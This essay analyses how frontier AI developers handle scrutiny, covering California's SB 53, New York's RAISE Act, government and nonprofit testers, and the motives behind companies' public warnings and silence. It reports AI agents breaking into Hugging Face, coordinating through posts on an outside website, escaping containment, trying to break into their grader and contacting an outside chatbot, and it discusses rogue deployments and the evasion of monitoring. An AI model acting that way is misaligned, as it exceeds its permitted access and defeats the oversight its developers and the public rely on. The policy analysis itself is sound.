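# How frontier AI developers handle public scrutiny, and the transparency rules that apply to them

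## What it means to scrutinise an AI company

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It chooses which dangers to test its models for, runs most of the tests and keeps the results. Scrutiny here means attempts by outsiders (officials, researchers, journalists, legislators) to learn what the company knows about those dangers and to check whether its account is right. For years, outsiders depended almost entirely on the company's consent. Laws in California and the European Union now make some disclosure compulsory, but outsiders still depend on consent for most of what they can see and nearly all of what they can test.

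### The companies and what they hold

Few companies are frontier developers, and lawmakers define them by computing power and revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which leading developers cooperate on safety, had nearly the same list of members in mid-2025. Its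 *Membership* page names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither list names xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although it too has agreed to let the US government test its models.

Anyone can probe a model once it is on sale. Before then, and for models that a company keeps for its own use, outsiders mostly rely on what the company shares. Even after release, the most informative records, such as the raw text of the model's reasoning or the logs of what it did during training, tend to stay inside the company. *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models* (Swift, 2025) reports that a group of scholars who advised California's governor found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development.

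Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an evidence dilemma for policymakers. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed, and the companies hold much of the expertise that could settle the matter. Experts also move into the companies and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the companies' confidential reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

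Outsiders do not depend entirely on what a company discloses. The hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was already public knowledge when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own models had done it. Outside researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) described the hack and the posts in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive. The researchers could find the posts because they were public, but no outsider could have found OpenAI's internal logs that way.

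### Four forms of scrutiny

People use the word transparency for four practices: publication, disclosure to a government in confidence, outside access (letting people who do not work for the developer test a model or inspect records themselves), and answering questions from people the company did not choose. To see how these differ, suppose that on 1 March staff at a large frontier developer test a model it plans to release in September, and find that it can break into well-defended corporate networks without human guidance. That evening, only the testers, their managers and perhaps a few executives know.

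The general public may well be the last to learn about a model. Developers customarily publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards, when they release the model. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report before or at deployment, and it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for use. Giving the model to an evaluator does not count, and neither does internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company. The company's engineers could therefore use the model every day for six months before the public read anything about it. The report in September would have to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but the company could redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*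 (2025) objects to this timing. It proposes that labs test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and give assurances about nonpublic models too, but concedes that openness sometimes weakens security.

California's Office of Emergency Services could learn of the result sooner. A large developer must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. If the developer sent its last summary on 28 February, the March finding could wait until the end of May. The developer might leave the finding out even then, because it makes the first judgement on whether an ability to break into networks poses a catastrophic risk and whether that risk comes from internal use. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute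 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" sooner, within 15 days, but an alarming test score alone does not qualify, because the term requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test to subvert the developer's controls. New York's version of the law, in force from 1 January 2027, shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In California, developers submit both the summaries and the incident reports through a confidential portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), and the statute exempts both from public-records requests.

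A rival's security team could in principle also learn about the March test in confidence, months before any customer did. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and gave an update on the sharing of threats and vulnerabilities in February 2026.

With outside access, someone beyond the company could see the danger in March, provided the company lets them in. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its evaluators can measure what a model can do when it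 does not refuse. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated agreements, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported, bringing the total to five American developers. CAISI's work combines outside access with confidential disclosure. Its evaluators could confirm the March result themselves, perhaps in a classified setting, and the public might never hear of it.

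The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation with more than 100 technical staff inside the UK's science and technology department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill.

Private organisations also test AI systems. METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Apollo Research studies "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue aims nobody intended them to have. *About Apollo* describes the organisation's evaluations for all the major labs, its recent change into a public benefit corporation, and its product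 for monitoring AI agents.

Questions from people the company did not choose are the least comfortable form of scrutiny, since the company controls neither the subject nor the timing. On 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI with questions to be answered by 24 September. He asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, when OpenAI first learned that agents were using outside websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. A company that writes its own report can leave such matters out. But a senator's letter does not by itself oblige the company to reply, and people cannot ask about a test they have never heard of. In the March case, such questions would probably come only after a leak, an accident or the September release.

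A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, and in September 2026 the two best-known developers both did. By then, Anthropic had opened its risk reports (periodic arguments about how much danger its models pose overall) to several outside reviews. METR's *Updates* records that in the spring Anthropic also let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring. Yet *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company declined to submit its latest model to AISI. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked both companies in September to hold new models back from the British testers until American officials had checked them. By 12 October, the British government said that its access would continue.

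A single grade for "transparency" would hide most of the variation in OpenAI's record. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it told the public that the new model was "less monitorable", which was an unflattering disclosure. Its record on outside access that summer was weaker. Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms on which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, audited the Hugging Face affair, and had given them data from a single week. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities in it.

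### Custom, promise and law

The company in the March case may feel obliged to tell someone because other developers would, because it has said it will, or because a statute requires it. What it could lose by staying silent differs a good deal among the three.

Some transparency practices are industry customs, such as publishing system cards and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have such a policy. A developer that ignores a custom breaks no rule, but it risks bad press and the distrust of customers, staff and officials. A company that does not mind these risks loses little by ignoring the custom. The Frontier Model Forum adds a modest incentive by requiring its members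 to publish their guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risk.

A promise, or voluntary commitment, is more specific than a habit, so critics can quote it word for word if the company breaks it. Companies made a set of these commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that technology chief executives signed another with the White House in September 2026. Suppose the developer's framework commits it to tell a government when a model passes a set threshold for hacking ability. Silence after 1 March would then be a breach that critics could date. The company could avoid the breach by rewriting the promise beforehand.

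Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report an incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold and far less for the leading developers, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

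The three sources overlap. The California Legislature found that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was still inconsistent and insufficient. It therefore made the custom compulsory. It also gave promises some legal force, since a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces the same $1 million penalty. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But the more precisely a company says what it will do, the more it exposes itself to a penalty, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

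Outside access still depends almost entirely on custom and developers' promises. A large developer must describe its approach to using third-party assessors and state how far they were involved with each new model, but the law appears to allow it to report no involvement at all.

### Transparency, verification and accountability

Transparency means information reaches someone outside the company. Verification means someone outside the company can determine whether that information is true. Accountability means someone can demand an answer and penalise the company for a bad one. If the company reports the March test honestly in its September system card, it has been transparent, but readers still cannot repeat the test or punish a false account of it.

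The gap between verification and accountability is clearest in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw record of their reasoning, and to non-public information on how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. None of the four companies had a right to approve the published report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. This was strong verification, and if our imaginary model had been at one of those companies that March, METR would have had access to it within weeks.

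But METR states that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began and dropped out. Participants could also redact what they had shared, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It explains such choices partly by its need for good working relationships with the companies, but it stands by its findings. METR refuses the companies' money but evidently still depends on them for access.

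Timing also limits verification. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. In the March case, a test in August would come after five months of possible internal use. The companies reasonably object that every outsider with an employee's access is another way in for a thief. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

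California's arrangement has the opposite weakness. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a false statement, but the Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries and has no right to run the test itself. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as relying on companies to disclose and empowering government bodies to verify, and they accept that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until it does, the most likely check on a misleading summary of the March result is one of the people who ran the test. SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate against employees responsible for managing such risks if they report reasonable fears of a catastrophe to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it does not give them that protection if they go to a newspaper.

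## Why companies warn the public about their own products

The heads of the best-known frontier developers have warned repeatedly since 2023 that their technology might lead to catastrophe, though no law requires them to say so. Critics suspect them of seeking favorable rules or advertising their products. A government that acts on the warnings may hand power to these companies if the critics are right, but one that ignores the warnings may act too late if the critics are wrong.

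### From one sentence to a call to slow down

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee that if AI went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He suggested licences or compulsory tests for models above a certain level of capability. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement. Altman signed the statement, which contained no proposed rules or commitments, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

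An open letter that spring asked for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page essay that warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilisation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

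In the September essay, Amodei went further and asked for slower progress, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that during the hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to and had tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress with their governments' help, and that those governments then try to reach terms with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised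 to give evaluators this access whether or not its rivals did.

OpenAI's bluntest warning that month came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years, thinks nobody is prepared for it, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary but cannot solve the problem alone.

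OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's technical safeguards and a case in which they failed to prevent a breach. The fullest press summary is in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI concedes that during research it cannot yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. It therefore trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors all their activity in research, and has built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, an agent exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The 35-second limit does not cover the time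 people take to decide to give the order. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits by outsiders, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate as models cross successive thresholds, but it did not say who would enforce this, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's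 *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

### Sincerity, influence and advertising

People who believe the warnings can base their case on Amodei's own account. On this view, the people who train frontier models see problems before anyone else, and they have seen many since the summer of 2026. A careful company that stopped alone would leave AI development to careless rivals or authoritarian governments, so it keeps building and tries to persuade everyone to slow down together, which requires warning the public. RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrated the argument with hypothetical odds. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when your company builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance when a rival does, then stopping alone makes things worse.

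Amodei's history fits this reading, since his work on AI's risks began in 2016, long before Anthropic had a product. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha rejects the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect a market position, and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what is coming. The weakest premise is that one's own company is more careful than the others. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all do, they all race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

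Other critics see an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. They reason that governments lack the expertise to define the danger and will borrow a definition from the companies, which will favour rules they already meet. A slower race would also preserve a company's lead if it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such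 as the use of AI in weapons. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training.

Some of OpenAI's past conduct supports the suspicion that AI companies warn about their products to shape regulation in their own favour. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman toured the world calling for regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman in May 2025 about a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He had suggested licences to the Senate two years earlier. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal also invites suspicion. It offered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for its thresholds. Pachocki admitted that laboratories' scores are hard to compare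 and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) adds that OpenAI's supporting figures came from internal code, which outsiders cannot examine.

Anthropic's proposals fit the theory less well. Passages quoted by Mowshowitz show that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and that he opposes letting a company escape liability merely because it complied. A company trying to fix the rules in its favour would more likely want a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. Amodei would also let the government block the training of new models, including Anthropic's. But Washington showed little sign of passing any such law that autumn. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself on Safety* describes a White House content with a voluntary pact. A company risks little by asking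 for strict laws when the president will not sign them, and if it looks responsible, the government may let it police itself.

The advertising theory starts from the fact that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Investors and customers pay for power, and they may give little weight to a disaster that would affect everyone equally, so a company short of money has a reason to frighten people. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay also read as "a positioning statement". The September warnings came as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Companies may also make some announcements because they are convenient. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when Altman raised the idea of a joint safety pause with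 rival laboratories, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

But advertising explains claims of power better than admissions of failure. A business choosing an AI agent isn't reassured to hear that the developer took two and a half hours to stop one, or that its newest model is harder to monitor. Amodei also wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face hack, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic.

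Several kinds of evidence could help separate these motives. A sincere company should tell regulators in private what it tells the public, so lobbying records are better evidence than essays. It should also support some rules that hurt it more than its rivals, and publish specific findings that embarrass it. A company trying to capture its regulator would support rules written around its existing practices. Warnings made to raise money should cluster before share sales and fade afterwards. Amodei's second essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. This is slight evidence against the simplest version of the advertising theory, although a listed company still has reason to support its share price.

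One person can have all three motives, and Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good almost requires it. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a reputation for responsibility attracts staff, and rivals copy the practices that earned it. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. In this theory, the commercial advantage serves the sincere aim. A warning can also be true even if the motives behind it are mixed. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the labs "lousy messengers" but thinks it foolish to ignore them. METR's finding about rogue deployments gives the warnings some outside support.

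### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that costs the speaker nothing to send and commits them to nothing. It can inform listeners when both sides want the same outcome, but otherwise they have little reason to believe it. The extinction statement of 2023 was close to pure cheap talk. A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because it would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education, which can reveal ability to employers if able people find it easier to acquire.

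A costly act shows that a company takes the danger seriously only if the act would cost a pretender more. Suppose a company gains *b* if the public believes it is sincere, and an act costs a sincere company *s* and a pretender *p*. When *s* < *b* < *p*, only the sincere company gains by doing it, so the act separates the two. If the act costs both the same, either both will do it or neither will, and outsiders learn nothing about which is sincere.

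Anthropic's delay is the most prominent test of this so far. The company put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the aim was to improve the alignment of the next model and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In principle, the delay is a greater sacrifice for an insincere company, because it would lose the time without getting the better security that a sincere company would value.

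The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less impressed by the delay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the group's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can continue their other research, including running smaller experiments and improving their methods, and the January run will benefit from whatever they learn.

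The six weeks apply to a single training run, and the two to three days to the arrival of dangerous AI. Anthropic could therefore lose a good deal of business from a late model while the world gained almost no time. But the continuing research that shrinks the public benefit also shrinks the company's sacrifice, since a later model trained with better methods wins back part of what the delay lost. Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and have needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. In that case, an insincere company would have lost nothing from the delay either. Jacob Young answered that such a public fake pause would probably provoke someone inside to expose it. RogerDearnaley pointed to other sacrifices, including the transfer of a significant number of researchers from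 capabilities to safety.

Outsiders could settle much of this if they could see Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision and how it used its computers during the delay. The embedded evaluators the company has begun working with might be able to check both. Letting them in may be a better signal than the delay, because an evaluator with an employee's access is a greater risk to a company with something to hide than to an honest company.

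Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Lifland's group rates this well above the pretraining delay. In the group's model, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. However, Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it, and 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law. The gap is equally consistent with Amodei's view that no company can go very far alone and with wanting credit for a rule without accepting its drawbacks.

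The critics' larger complaint is that Anthropic rejects the step that would require the biggest sacrifice from it. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. It doubts that a year or two of extra care would make superintelligence safe. The dispute is mostly about how hard alignment is, and someone who sides with the AI Futures Project can still believe that Amodei is sincere.

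OpenAI's pauses are harder to read as signals because they followed incidents, and a company that cared only about its reputation might well have paused too. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it meant to release next. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. By then its agents had broken into another company, and evidence suggested that its next model might reach the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's new monitoring is a more informative signal, because it takes up computing power for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates that amount at about 20 percent of what the monitored models use, and an auditor could check the estimate.

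### Warnings as evidence against the speaker

Warnings that had no consequences for a company when they were made can still be used against it later. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. As *Claims Journal* reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a party's own statements against it, and a company whose chief executive has described a catastrophe in print will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

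Six days later, on the eve of Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the same organisation's one-sentence warning in 2023. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week.

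Amodei gives a partial answer in his second essay. He wrote that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead. But he conceded that being ahead "accelerates the field", which is much of what the signatories allege.

Both the lawsuit and the statement make it riskier for companies to warn the public, but in different ways. The Center for AI Safety criticised the gap between what Anthropic says and does, which a company can narrow by changing its conduct. Such criticism harms insincere companies more than sincere ones, so the warnings that remain are more believable. A lawsuit that treats the warning itself as proof of wrongdoing penalises honest and dishonest companies alike, and the easiest way to guard against another is to say less. American courts generally do not accept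 a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Warnings have no comparable protection. A listed company must also consider how securities law applies to what it says.

So far the lawsuit has not silenced any company leaders. Altman and Amodei both published new warnings within three weeks of it. Any loss of candour is more likely among less senior staff, where outsiders would not notice it. A cautious lawyer might well cut a sentence from a safety report saying that a model failed a particular test, because it could be far more useful to a plaintiff than another essay about fears for humanity that a chief executive has expressed publicly for years.

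Saying little does not offer much protection either, since the plaintiffs also sued Meta. Meta's leaders have always expressed less concern about catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not sign the 2023 statement and ridiculed the idea that AI would take over the world. In *Personal Superintelligence*, which set out the company's aims in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns" but gave them only a few lines. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but he founded xAI, which SpaceX now owns, the same year. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan in September 2026, as Karpf notes, but approving someone else's proposal required very little of him.

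Companies that publish fewer warnings about their products are not necessarily more secretive. Meta took part in METR's pilot and xAI agreed to testing by the American government, which an official who read only the companies' essays would have missed. However, officials have much less from Meta that they can quote when they question the company.

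## Why companies stay silent, and what silence shows

Outsiders can infer little just from Meta's relative quiet about catastrophic risk, because companies withhold information for legitimate reasons as well as shameful ones. A developer may fear helping an attacker or a competitor, or losing a lawsuit. It may be in the middle of a share sale, a government may have asked it to say nothing, or it may have run out of time. But a company with an embarrassing result to hide can cite the same reasons.

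A company may withhold information to keep it from attackers or competitors. They can read what the company publishes, but they do not normally see what it gives to a regulator, or to an evaluator who has promised to protect it. If confidential disclosure would meet the company's concern and the company still refuses to share the information that way, the concern does not explain the refusal.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

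The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for harm that could come from spreading true information. A developer that withholds details on these grounds has to believe that they would help an attacker, that the attacker does not already have them, and that publishing them would harm the public more than it helped. These premises can support withholding the details, but they rarely support hiding the fact that a danger exists. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Publishing the exact questions those users asked might teach others what to try, so Anthropic has good reason to withhold them even while telling the public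 about the attempts.

The risk of helping attackers would be a poor excuse for OpenAI's silence about the posts its agents apparently left on an abandoned German website. Anyone could already read the posts, and knowing only that agents were using outside sites to coordinate would not have helped an attacker much.

Companies can address most of this concern by disclosing the details in confidence. The owner of a vulnerable system needs them to repair it, and an evaluator needs them to judge how bad the problem is. Sharing them more widely gives thieves more targets, as METR's stolen key showed, but that risk justifies requiring a secure room, not refusing every outsider. Publishing the details also tends to become less dangerous over time. The flaws that METR's and Redwood's employees found in OpenAI's monitoring system were dangerous to publish while attackers could still exploit them, but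 much less so after a repair.

The case for protecting trade secrets is that competitors would copy a published method, so the company that developed it would earn less from its research, and companies would fund less research as a result. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware, its training data and the computing power used to train it, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Competition was a plausible reason to withhold details of how the model was built, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold safety test results, because a competitor who learns that a model deceived its testers cannot build anything with that knowledge.

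Trade secrecy also doesn't justify withholding information from an auditor. OpenAI may reasonably refuse to show Google and Anthropic the internal code behind the figures for its proposed safety thresholds. But it was recommending rules for the whole industry, and an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could check the figures without sharing the code. Companies disclose commercial secrets when the reward is large enough. To sell its shares, Anthropic disclosed publicly, where competitors could see it, that it relied on a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for a large portion of its revenue.

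### Lawsuits, government requests and deadlines

A company's lawyers may advise silence because plaintiffs can quote its statements, a jury may hear an honest worry as an admission of fault, and executives owe it to shareholders not to lose money needlessly. These reasons justify keeping legal advice and early guesses about blame from the public and from opponents in court. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is a fair example. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the department designated the company a national security risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.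 The company could reasonably keep its lawyers' estimate of its chances private, but it did tell investors that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended.

Fear of a lawsuit cannot justify withholding information that someone needs to protect themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face needed to know what they had touched. Silence would only have shifted the loss from OpenAI, which caused it, to Hugging Face.

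Confidentiality does less to reduce a company's legal risk than to protect hazardous information or trade secrets. Most American courts hold that a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator can no longer claim the privilege against anyone else. California exempts its confidential safety reports from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still ask a court to order the company to produce its own copy. A developer that hesitates to tell even a regulator about a failed test may have a good legal reason. Legislators could remove much of this risk by protecting such reports from use in lawsuits, though that would put people the company has harmed at some disadvantage.

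When a government asks a company to stay silent, the company can argue that officials know of threats it doesn't, are responsible for national security, and make judgements it cannot check. This argument is convincing if publishing the results of a classified test by CAISI, the American government's tester, would reveal which government systems a model could enter. It was less convincing in September 2026, when the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers, who work for an allied government and already keep their work confidential. The request applied only to those testers, so it gave the companies no reason to withhold anything from anyone else.

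A government request can also be hard to refuse. In February, according to Nolan, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused, and the district court later ruled that the government had retaliated. A company in that position can often disclose that a request exists, even if it cannot disclose the contents. Confidential disclosure tests the company's good faith only if someone independent of the officials who asked for silence, such as a legislative committee with security clearance, also sees the material.

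Lack of time can be a reason to delay disclosure, but is seldom a reason to withhold it altogether. Skilled staff need days or weeks to prepare an accurate account, and readers may act on errors in a hasty one. Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October without full accounts for the quarter that had ended on 30 September, and some critics accused it of hiding them. It had a motive, because growth had slowed that quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rejected the accusation because 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the required standard, and expected the results in the next amendment. This kind of explanation is easier to check than most because it no longer holds once the company has had enough time to prepare the account.

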